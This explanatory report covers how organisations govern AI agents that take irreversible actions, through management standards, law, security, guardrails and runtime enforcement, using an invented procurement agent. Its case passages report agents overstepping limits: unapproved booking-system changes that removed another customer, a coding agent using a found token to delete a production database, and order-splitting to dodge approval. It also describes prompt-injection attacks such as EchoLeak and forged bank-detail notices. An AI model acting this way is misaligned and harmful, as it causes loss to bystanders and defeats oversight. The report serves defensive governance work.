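# Governing AI agents that take irreversible or consequential actions: how risk management, law, cybersecurity, guardrails and runtime enforcement divide the work

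## What the layers are and what each one decides

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools that can change things outside it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy software, resolve IT tickets and buy supplies. Governing an agent means deciding which changes it may make, on whose authority, and what happens after a bad change. These decisions fall to people who seldom work together: managers, lawyers, security staff, the engineers who build the agent, and whoever runs the software that checks its actions.

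There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Ordinary generative AI produces text, images or code for a person to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents by their connections to other software, which let them act without waiting for a person.

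Agents also differ from older automation, which calls the same programs in the same order every time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that the language model determines the actions, their order and their number only while the agent is running. The same task can therefore produce a different execution path (the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far) on each attempt, and they have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. Because of this variation, nobody can verify the agent's behaviour in advance.

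### How a tool call becomes an outside effect

A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema listing the inputs it expects. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, containing the tool's name and a value for each input.

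Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a loop. The application sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. Code in the application reads the tool's name and inputs, runs the operation and sends the result back. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

In an agent that buys supplies for a company, the model might emit a call to `issue_purchase_order` with a vendor number and the amount EUR 3,200. This call is only a request. The order is placed when the application passes those values to the purchasing system, and until then another program or a person can stop it.

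The company deploying the agent does not always control that gap. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call only after it has finished. The Model Context Protocol lets the model invoke tools by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but this is a "should" in the specification, not a requirement, and the protocol does not prescribe how to ask for approval. A product can therefore follow the protocol and still run every call without a person seeing it.

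### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If a chatbot gives the wrong bank details, someone still has to believe them and make the transfer before any money goes to the wrong account, whereas an agent with a payment tool that makes the same mistake has already sent the money.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes to an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. As a response to the user's request, this was a success, but the removed customer had no part in the conversation and no chance to object.

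Small misunderstandings also do more harm when an agent can act on them. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 report that Google's Gemini CLI coding assistant misread a failed attempt to create a directory and went on to remove files. In a chat window, the same mistake would only have produced a wrong statement about a folder. Errors can also grow as a task proceeds. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure early in a supply-chain task that leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

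Mind the GAP, a study cited by Koch (2026) in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, found that a model's safety in text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls.

Many tool calls are harmless, and a company that treated them all alike would get little use from its agent. The actions that need governing are consequential ones, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo, or that materially affect people, money, safety, legal rights or important systems. Meeting either condition is enough, so a large payment counts even if the bank could still recall it. Both conditions appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to involve people where actions "have high impact or are difficult to reverse". IMDA also lists high-stakes and irreversible actions separately, and its examples of irreversible actions include sending a message, permanently deleting data and making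 a payment. Whether an action is consequential depends on its effect rather than the tool used, since the same email function can remind a colleague about lunch or commit the company to a contract. Reversibility comes in degrees, so the definition identifies the actions that need attention without ranking them.

### The five layers

A layer is a group of controls that do the same job, act at the same point and have the same kind of owner. Five layers apply to consequential actions.

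| Layer | Question it settles | When it acts | Usual owner | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | What may agents do here, and who answers for them? | Before deployment, and afterwards at each review | Senior management and risk staff | Approved uses, spending limits, named owners |
| Legal duties | What must the company do, or never do, whatever its own preferences? | Before deployment, continuously, and afterwards when something goes wrong | Legal and compliance staff | Requirements that the other layers have to meet |
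| Cybersecurity baseline | What can the agent reach at all? | Continuously | Security team | An agent with its own identity and a short list of accessible systems |
| Guardrails | Does this input or output look wrong? | Continuously while the agent runs | Product and engineering team | Fewer bad proposals, and warnings about suspicious ones |
| Runtime enforcement | May this exact action go ahead now? | At the moment of action, before it takes effect | Platform or security team, applying limits the business has set | A decision to allow, block or ask a person, and a record of it |

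A management system is an organisation's documented set of policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and improvements. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. Legal duties come from outside the organisation and apply regardless of how much risk it is willing to accept. A cybersecurity baseline is the minimum set of security controls that any deployment must have. These include separate identities, isolation and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

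Guardrails and runtime enforcement differ in where the check runs. A guardrail is a check or instruction inside the agent's application, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a filter on what the model reads. Kaptein and colleagues object that such checks operate under the agent's own authority, so an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them. Runtime enforcement is a check outside the agent that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. Koch, for example, uses "runtime guardrails" for checks that belong in the table's bottom row.

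Human approval has no row of its own. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a governance mechanism can require approval but that approval can't replace the mechanism, since something still has to decide when to ask, whom to ask and what to show them. In the five-layer arrangement, the management system names the approver and the runtime layer holds the action until that person replies. Logs have no row either, because all five layers depend on them.

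The owners column is partly based on IMDA's illustration, which makes leaders responsible for permitted uses, product teams for building and testing, and cybersecurity teams for baseline security. The illustration names no separate owner for runtime enforcement, so that job could easily be left unassigned.

This five-layer arrangement is a synthesis of official frameworks and research from 2025 and 2026, and no official standard sets it out as a whole. Others divide the subject differently. Koch's method for deciding where each control belongs, from April 2026, uses four layers: governance objectives, design-time constraints, runtime mediation and assurance feedback. The 4C framework, which Abuadbba and colleagues proposed in February 2026, sorts risks by where they arise: Core (the agent's infrastructure and access), Connection (its dealings with other agents), Cognition (its beliefs and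 goals) and Compliance (law, policy and ethics). The five-layer version divides the work by owner and timing, so it is better at showing who has left something undone and worse at explaining why an agent went wrong.

### Why one layer is not enough

Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent "still lacks meaningful runtime controls". This is because ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards describe how an organisation should manage AI but do not define a language for writing rules that a machine could apply to a proposed payment. An auditor can find every policy signed, every role filled and every risk assessment up to date while the agent still holds a credential that lets it empty the account. Koch worked from public descriptions of the ISO standards and did not inspect any companies, so the argument concerns what such documents can do and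 does not establish how often the gap occurs.

Abuadbba and colleagues make the same point with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. It let an attacker extract data by planting instructions in material the assistant read, without the user clicking on anything. A company could have had an excellent data policy and still leaked data, because nothing enforced the policy when Copilot retrieved documents and used tools.

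Runtime enforcement has the opposite weakness, because it applies a limit reliably but cannot determine whether the limit is sensible. Software can hold a payment of EUR 5,200 because it exceeds a limit of EUR 5,000. If someone had typed 50,000 by mistake, the software would enforce that limit just as reliably. Some of an organisation's requirements also cannot be written as rules of this kind. Koch's example is the requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and open to challenge, which takes human judgement over many decisions.

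Strict access control can prevent an action outright, since an agent without a payment credential cannot pay anyone. But it works on categories of action, so the other layers are still needed. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read a database and permission to send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send confidential records to a stranger. To forbid the combination, a check has to take into account what the agent did earlier. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but this point hardly depends on experimental evidence.

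The cyber agencies advise against relying on any single security mechanism. MSD, a pharmaceutical firm with 75,000 employees, has written the dependence between layers into its procedures. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency and, according to IMDA's case study, is installing a runtime policy layer before it enables the higher levels. The management system decides how much freedom an agent may have and requires a working runtime check before granting more. The case study describes a plan in progress, so there is no evidence in it yet of how well the check performs.

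### The procurement agent

The agent that buys supplies is an invented example, adapted from Koch's case of an agent that drafts purchase orders. In this version, the agent issues the orders and pays the invoices.

The agent has six tools, three of which only read information: `search_vendors` searches the company's directory of approved vendors, `get_contract` retrieves agreed terms and prices, and `get_quotes` collects offers for the model to compare. The other three change something outside the agent. `issue_purchase_order` sends a vendor an order, which may bind the company. `pay_invoice` moves money out of the company's bank account. `send_message` writes to vendors and colleagues. Company policy allows orders to approved vendors only and requires a person to approve any order or payment above EUR 5,000. That figure comes from Koch, who calls it illustrative, and no standard prescribes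 it.

Simple mistakes are the most likely problem. The agent might pay an invoice twice, or call the right tool with the number of a similarly named vendor. It may also meet its goal in a way nobody wanted, which the cyber agencies call specification gaming. For example, an agent asked to get twelve laptops quickly at EUR 1,000 each might place three orders of EUR 4,000, none of which goes to an approver.

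Outsiders can also manipulate the agent. A stranger writes the quote that the agent reads, and can add a false notice that the vendor's bank details have changed. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in its reading material as an instruction. The agencies describe a worse case, also in procurement. An organisation gives its agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

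Approval can fail even when the agent asks for it. A manager might approve an order for EUR 9,000, only for the amount or vendor to change before it goes out. Or the manager might have forty requests waiting and read none of them properly. IMDA lists skewed vendor selection among the unfair actions agents can take. This bias is harder to spot, because an agent that always passes over small suppliers might never place an order that looks wrong by itself.

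Guidance differs on whether the company should run this agent at all. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and paying invoices doesn't easily fit that description. IMDA is more permissive and discusses agents that make payments, with human approval at the critical steps. The company in the example has read both and wants to go ahead, so a named person there has to take responsibility for the decision.

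## Management-system frameworks: owners, risk limits and approval to deploy

Before the procurement agent places its first order, someone has to decide whether it may place orders, how much it may spend, and who is responsible for the result. These decisions belong to the management system. Many companies already have one for quality or information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI.

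### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as 42001, comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including sole traders. Its clauses follow the same numbering as the ISO standards for quality and information security, so a company that follows one of those can extend its existing system. The clauses are convenient to explain in order, though organisations need not implement them in that order.

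The company first sets the scope, meaning the parts of the organisation that the management system covers. To do this, it has to identify its interested parties. An interested party is anyone who can influence a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. For the procurement agent, that includes the finance department and vendors who never win an order.

Senior management then issues an AI policy, which states the company's intentions and direction, and assigns roles and authority. The policy might commit the company to treating suppliers fairly without explaining how. The roles affect the agent more directly, because somebody needs the authority to switch it off.

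Planning includes two assessments that are easy to confuse. The AI risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The AI system impact assessment focuses on how the system could affect individuals, groups and society, and its results feed into the risk assessment. An ordinary risk assessment would probably catch the agent paying an invoice twice, because the company would lose money. A bias against small suppliers may cost the company nothing, so it is more likely to come up in the impact assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 on structuring an impact assessment.

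The company next chooses how to treat each risk and records its choices in a statement of applicability. This document lists the controls the company considers necessary and gives reasons for including or leaving out the controls in Annex A, the standard's reference list. For example, a company that buys its agent might leave out some controls on training data because it trains no models. The statement is probably the most useful document in the system for an outsider, since it shows what the company decided not to do. Designated managers must also approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

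Operation means carrying out the plan. The company performs the assessments and repeats them at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It monitors the results, runs internal audits and reports to senior management, who review the whole system. Its own staff or an outside firm acting on its behalf may conduct the internal audits.

When practice departs from a requirement, the company has to deal with the cause as well as the instance. Suppose an auditor finds that the agent has split a laptop purchase into orders too small to need approval. Cancelling the orders fixes that purchase, but corrective action under the standard would also prevent further splitting, perhaps by applying the approval limit to the combined total of all orders to the same vendor on the same day.

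### What a certificate attests

An organisation can hire a certification body to audit its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. DQS, one such body, describes the standard as a framework for assessing an AI management system. The certificate shows that auditors found the system in conformity with the standard, within a stated scope, but not that anyone tested whether a particular agent would pay a forged invoice.

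The standard allows a management system to cover only part of an organisation, so its scope may leave out the agent. For example, a company could certify its customer-service division while its purchasing department runs an agent that no auditor has seen.

A certificate also reveals little about how strict the company's limits are. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A company that plans to let its agent pay anything under EUR 50,000, and does so, could count as effective. An auditor might still object if that limit contradicted the company's own risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

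A supplier's certificate concerns how the supplier runs its business and cannot cover the permissions that a customer later gives the agent. A buyer offered one as reassurance should ask to see its scope and the statement of applicability.

### The NIST framework and its revision

The main American counterpart is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

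Govern covers policies, responsibilities and risk culture, and it supports the other three functions. Map means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong in that setting. For the procurement agent, mapping would show that strangers write many of the documents it reads. Measure means testing and tracking the risks, for instance by giving the agent a thousand old invoices, including some duplicates, and counting how many it pays twice. Manage means ranking the risks and deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead. If the agent pays too many duplicates, the company might let it place orders but leave payments to staff.

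The framework involves much the same work as ISO/IEC 42001, but without the clauses, audits and certificates. Under both, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the same four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, explains that US agencies now use this term for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, following an executive order that autumn. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version.

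NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. By mid-2026 it listed a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure (April 2026), but none for agents. NIST had asked the public for information on securing agents, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific profile or overlay among the most repeated requests in the replies. Respondents also repeatedly asked for a deterministic layer for enforcing policy, so at least some wanted more than a management document.

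NIST has a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury sees in NIST's recent work a growing federal focus on agent interoperability, identity management and security, which are largely matters for the cybersecurity baseline. Singapore's framework offers more guidance on who inside a company should own an agent.

### Dividing the work inside the company

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched the framework in January 2026 and presented it as the first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May and was updated on 5 June, after IMDA had collected feedback from more than 60 companies.

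The framework has four parts. An organisation first assesses the risks and limits them by choosing suitable uses and restricting the agent's tools and freedom. It then makes people accountable for the agent, puts technical controls in place, and equips users to meet their own responsibilities. IMDA intends organisations to repeat these steps, so an anomaly found in monitoring should prompt them to revisit the original assessment. The framework therefore covers all the layers except law, which it covers only lightly, but its first two parts are mostly management work.

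IMDA illustrates how four groups might share the duties. Leaders set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses and the procedure for escalating problems. Product teams write the requirements, test the agent, release it in phases, monitor it and teach people to use it. Security teams provide secure templates and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults promptly.

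In the procurement company, the users are the buyers who give the agent its tasks. They are likely to be the first to notice when it starts ordering the wrong paper.

The illustration does not show who is accountable for a particular agent. In Singapore, the accounting firm PwC addressed this by appointing a use case owner for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The firm's AI Factory builds the system and watches for changes in the underlying model, and specialists review every draft before anyone relies on it.

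This arrangement is useful because it makes someone outside the team that built the system accountable. But PwC's agents only produce drafts and cannot pay anyone, so they are a fairly easy test of it.

### Agents from other companies

Most companies will not build the whole agent themselves. IMDA's simplified supply chain runs from model developers through platform providers and system providers to the deployer and its end users, with other firms supplying tools. The model developer trains the language model, the system provider turns it into a working agent, and the deployer puts the agent to use. One company can fill several of these roles, as the procurement company would if it built its own agent on a rented model.

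IMDA says the deploying organisation and the people overseeing the agent remain accountable for its actions, whatever the contracts provide. Each party's legal duties are a separate matter. This accountability is awkward because the deployer often knows least about how the agent works. According to IMDA, a customer may struggle to find out what information a supplier's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the supplier stores and uses the data. Version 1.5 added the use of outside suppliers to the factors that make harm more likely.

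IMDA recommends that customers settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and ask the supplier for disclosures about what the agent can do. Customers should also check for technical features that give them some control, such as narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, customers can choose another supplier, build their own agent, or give the supplier's agent less to do.

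Suppose the procurement company's supplier refuses to provide a log of tool calls. After a wrong payment, the company might not be able to tell whether the agent had misread an invoice or somebody had tampered with it. Giving the agent `pay_invoice` would therefore be hard to justify, but the company could still use it to compare quotes, because a person would see the comparison before any money moved.

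MSD, the pharmaceutical firm whose agency levels were described earlier, by default allows agents built into a supplier's product to act only within that supplier's ecosystem. It reasons that suppliers test their agents inside their own products but may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross into other systems. This is a sensible default for a company that uses dozens of such products. It helps less where a single product does everything, since an agent confined to a finance package can still pay the wrong vendor.

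### What the procurement agent needs before it starts

This process has to end in a decision that other people can act on. The OCC's guidance for its examiners, issued in November 2026, is a good model for recording that decision, though it sets no requirements for banks or other companies. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may document before deployment: what the agent is designed to do and not to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

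For the procurement agent, the record might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of purchasing, who can suspend the agent at any time |
| Permitted uses | Ordering office supplies and IT equipment from approved vendors, and paying invoices that match an order |
| Risk limit | A person approves anything above EUR 5,000, counting together all orders or payments to one vendor in a day; payments without approval may not exceed EUR 20,000 a day in total |
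| Exception process | The finance director may permit one named departure from these rules, in writing, with an expiry date |
| Decision | Deploy for orders now, and for payments after a month of supervised trials |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to EUR 60,000 in wrong payments over a weekend, signed by the finance director |

The permitted uses should also state what the agent may not do. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has an agent that drafts memos on where a customer's wealth came from. According to IMDA, the agent runs only when a predefined process starts it, and it cannot decide whether the bank accepts the customer.

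The risk limit combines the EUR 5,000 threshold with a daily cap because the threshold alone does not limit total losses. An agent that paid each of 200 approved vendors an amount just within the threshold could spend about EUR 1 million in a day without asking anyone. A company can set these limits without defining a separate risk appetite for AI. The OCC does not require banks to have one, and tells examiners to treat AI as something that affects existing risks such as operational or credit risk. The procurement company can start with the spending limits it already sets for its buyers. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

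An exception suspends a rule, whereas an approval, such as a manager signing off a EUR 9,000 order, follows it. A company might need an exception when the only firm that makes a spare part is missing from its approved vendor list. If there is no legitimate way to grant one, staff under pressure will probably work around the rule, for example by adding the vendor to the list permanently. The runtime layer must also receive the exception in a form it can apply, or it will block the order anyway. Morrison Foerster include control exceptions among the matters a bank may report internally, which would help management see when exceptions have become routine.

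The decision on whether to deploy an agent must allow for refusal. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent, and matching an invoice to an order number may well be one of them. It also advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, in systems that handle financial transactions. A company can refuse one use and accept another, as the procurement company does by barring its agent from making payments for a month.

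The weekend figure in the last row comes from the daily cap. Finance staff check the agent's payments every working morning, so mistakes it makes after Friday's check stay hidden until Monday. Three days at EUR 20,000 gives a maximum of EUR 60,000, assuming that the cap works, staff recover nothing and Monday's check finds every mistake. It excludes bad payments that a manager has approved and any harm to suppliers. Despite these limits, the finance director has a specific figure to accept or reject. If it is too high, the company can lower the cap or check payments on Saturdays. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves the organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

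### Is this layer only paperwork?

A company could fill in every row of that table and satisfy a framework without controlling the agent it has deployed, which is the gap Koch describes. ISO/IEC 42001 does not close that gap by itself, because its drafters chose not to give specific guidance on management processes and left organisations to combine it with other standards and their own experience.

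But the objection applies only to records that change nothing. Somebody has to choose the EUR 5,000 limit, accept the possible loss and turn down unsuitable uses, and no policy engine can make these business judgements. If management does not make them, the engineer who sets up the agent will, possibly by leaving a field blank.

A company can test whether its records have any effect by taking a limit from the approved document, finding the setting that enforces it and submitting an order for EUR 5,001 in a test environment. IMDA recommends the same kind of check for OpenClaw, where the deployer attempts forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. The company can also check whether its approval process has ever refused or delayed an agent. If every agent has been approved, the proposals may all have been good, or reviewers may not be examining them.

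The evidence discussed here does not settle whether certification reduces harm. Koch's paper proposes a method and leaves testing it on real deployments to future work. The accounts from PwC and MSD describe how each firm organised its controls but do not compare incidents before and after. A simple comparison between certified and uncertified companies could also mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. The standard dates only from December 2023, and DQS says the number of certified organisations is still growing. For now, a buyer can reasonably treat a certificate as evidence of how a supplier is organised, but should test the agent separately.

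## Ranking an agent's actions by harm and reversibility

The deployment record limits what the procurement agent may spend. The agent also searches the vendor directory and writes to suppliers, and the company has to decide how closely to supervise each action. If it gave the whole agent one risk rating based on its riskiest tool, someone would have to approve every directory search. A single rating based on the agent's typical action would give payments no more scrutiny than searches.

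Rating the model has the same problem. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, note that the same model may only read a database in one deployment and be able to change it in another. They also separate reversibility from approval, because whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and the cost of reversing its effect, not on who authorised it. A payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a director approved it.

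In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgements. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be very different for an agent that pays invoices. Still, if irreversible actions are this rare, a company can check them carefully and let most other actions run unchecked.

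### From a list of tools to a set of tiers

To rank its agent's actions, a company can list the agent's tools and permissions, identify what each could change outside the agent, score those effects, and then assign each action to a tier that sets how much freedom the agent has.

The list of permissions has to include access that nobody meant the agent to use. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company hosting the data. The token gave access to everything in the account. A list of the tools PocketOS intended the agent to use might well have omitted deletion, so basing the list on the credentials the agent can reach is safer.

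Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost, such as cancelling a booking for a fixed fee. A single call can have several outside effects. A purchase order, for example, commits part of the budget, gives the vendor a document to rely on, and may start a delivery. The most serious effect determines the class, and any unclassified tool counts as irreversible.

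IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data or external systems, how wide its range of actions is, and how easily people can reverse them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to external systems, and whether another firm provides or operates the agent. External systems count towards both because an agent can leak data to them or overload them, and material from them can manipulate the agent.

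IMDA does not assign numbers or weights to these factors. Most of the likelihood factors describe the whole deployment, so they will be similar for everything the procurement agent does. The differences in risk between its actions will come mainly from impact.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for full reversibility. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. In their file tests, putting back a saved copy always erased the edits another person had made since.

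Reversibility can't replace a separate score for severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Blocking everything irreversible can also make an agent worse at its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that refused any change without an adequate way to reverse it, using simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. For one large model working for the retailer, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores don't directly measure harm, so the gate may have prevented damage that they don't reflect.

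People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The review was not an independent test because Sufi had helped draft the classes, but some of the disagreements had clear causes, such as whether to count outsiders who merely see a change. A company should therefore record the reason for each rank along with the rank.

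Labels from a tool's publisher don't reliably show how harmful or reversible its actions are. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets publishers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and about a quarter of the results differed from their draft classification.

### What makes an action irreversible

Deleting data without a usable backup is technically irreversible. PocketOS appeared to be in this position after an AI coding agent deleted its database. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the firm's founder complains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway, which also keeps offsite backups, recovered the data. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production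 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outcome was apparently worse in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, where the deletion erased months of work and the show could not air.

A signed contract is legally irreversible in the sense that one party usually can't cancel it alone. The procurement company could delete a purchase order from its own system and still owe the vendor for twelve laptops. It also can't count on legal protection from its agent's mistakes. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases by AI as murky.

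A sent email is hard to undo in practice because, even if the sender can delete a copy, the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Safin and Balta class email as reversible in an example where an agent sends incoming documents to departments of a public body and the staff who receive them can catch mistakes. Both judgements are reasonable, because a colleague can return a misdirected document, while an outside recipient such as a competitor probably won't.

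Some actions become irreversible only after a deadline. A bank may be able to recall a payment for some hours. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted immediately, so a deletion through that interface should have ranked as harder to reverse. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if somebody checks the action before the deadline for reversing it. The procurement company's finance staff check payments on working mornings. If its bank allowed six hours for a recall, a payment made on Friday evening would be final long before anyone saw it.

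A company can sometimes improve an action's rank by changing the tool. Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent writes a draft and the official record changes only after a separate step. If `issue_purchase_order` only created a draft, staff could discard a mistaken one without consequence. Sending the draft to the vendor would be as hard to reverse as before, so that step would need its own rank.

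### How Dayos and MSD set their tiers

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent built on its own platform. The agent reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. According to IMDA's case study, the change took 45 days and cut annual licensing costs by $121,000.

Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

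| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
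| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people handle these |

For each Tier 1 ticket, the agent records how it classified the request and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

Besides severity and reversibility, it is useful to ask whether people can review the action. An engineer can read a proposed fix for a broken connection, but nobody has time to review every password reset. If an action is dangerous and too frequent to review, the company has to limit it in some other way or not let the agent take it.

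The case study is Dayos's own account of a platform it sells. It gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether the tiers were right. Access requests are a doubtful fit for Tier 1, because a person given access by mistake still knows what they read after the access is withdrawn. Waghmare and Sufi class access changes as hard to recover and would ask a person each time. Dayos puts permission changes in Tier 3, but the case study doesn't explain how these differ from access requests.

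MSD ranks agents instead of individual actions. Its five levels take into account what an agent may do, which data it can use and how closely people supervise it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go through enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD is installing runtime enforcement before it enables the highest levels of agency.

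The two methods work well together because MSD's levels determine how much review an agent needs before deployment, and tiers like those at Dayos determine what it may do afterwards. A company that used only the levels could approve an agent after a thorough review and still have no rule for telling its harmless calls from its dangerous ones.

### Ranking the procurement agent's actions

Applied to the procurement agent, the three questions might give the following results. The answers are invented, like the company.

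| Action | How bad is a mistake? | Can the company undo it? | Can a person review each one? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search vendors, read contracts, collect quotes | Minor | Nothing to undo | No, there are hundreds | 1 |
| Message a colleague | Minor | Usually, with a correction | Not worth the time | 1 |
| Message a vendor | Moderate; it could reveal a rival's price | Not once the vendor has read it | Yes, about ten a day | 2 |
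| Order up to EUR 5,000 | Moderate | Only if the vendor agrees | No, there are dozens a day | 1, within the spending limit |
| Pay an invoice up to EUR 5,000 | Moderate | For some hours | No, there are dozens a day | 3 for the first month, then 1 within the daily cap |
| Order or pay more than EUR 5,000 | High | As for smaller amounts | Yes, a few a week | 2, with payments in 3 for the first month |
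| Change a vendor's bank details | High | Yes, but not the payments already sent | Yes | 3 |

Small orders don't meet Dayos's standard for Tier 1, because the vendor might refuse to cancel them. The company still lets the agent place them on its own because it cannot review them all and can tolerate a loss of that size. Waghmare and Sufi allow a similar compromise for compensable actions, in which a pre-approved budget replaces individual approvals.

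A budget would not help with vendor messages, because a single message can reveal a confidential price. The company therefore treats `send_message` differently depending on the recipient. The system that enforces the tiers has to check each call's inputs as well as the tool's name.

The agent has no tool for changing bank details, and the company should not add one. IMDA prefers using access controls to make a forbidden call impossible over instructing the agent not to make it. The row is still worth including because it may stop a future engineer from adding the tool for convenience.

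### Where ranking fails

Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result. Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage cuts how long backups are kept from a month to a day, and then overwrites some old records. Staff could reverse either change that day. Two days later the older backups have expired, and nobody can recover the records.

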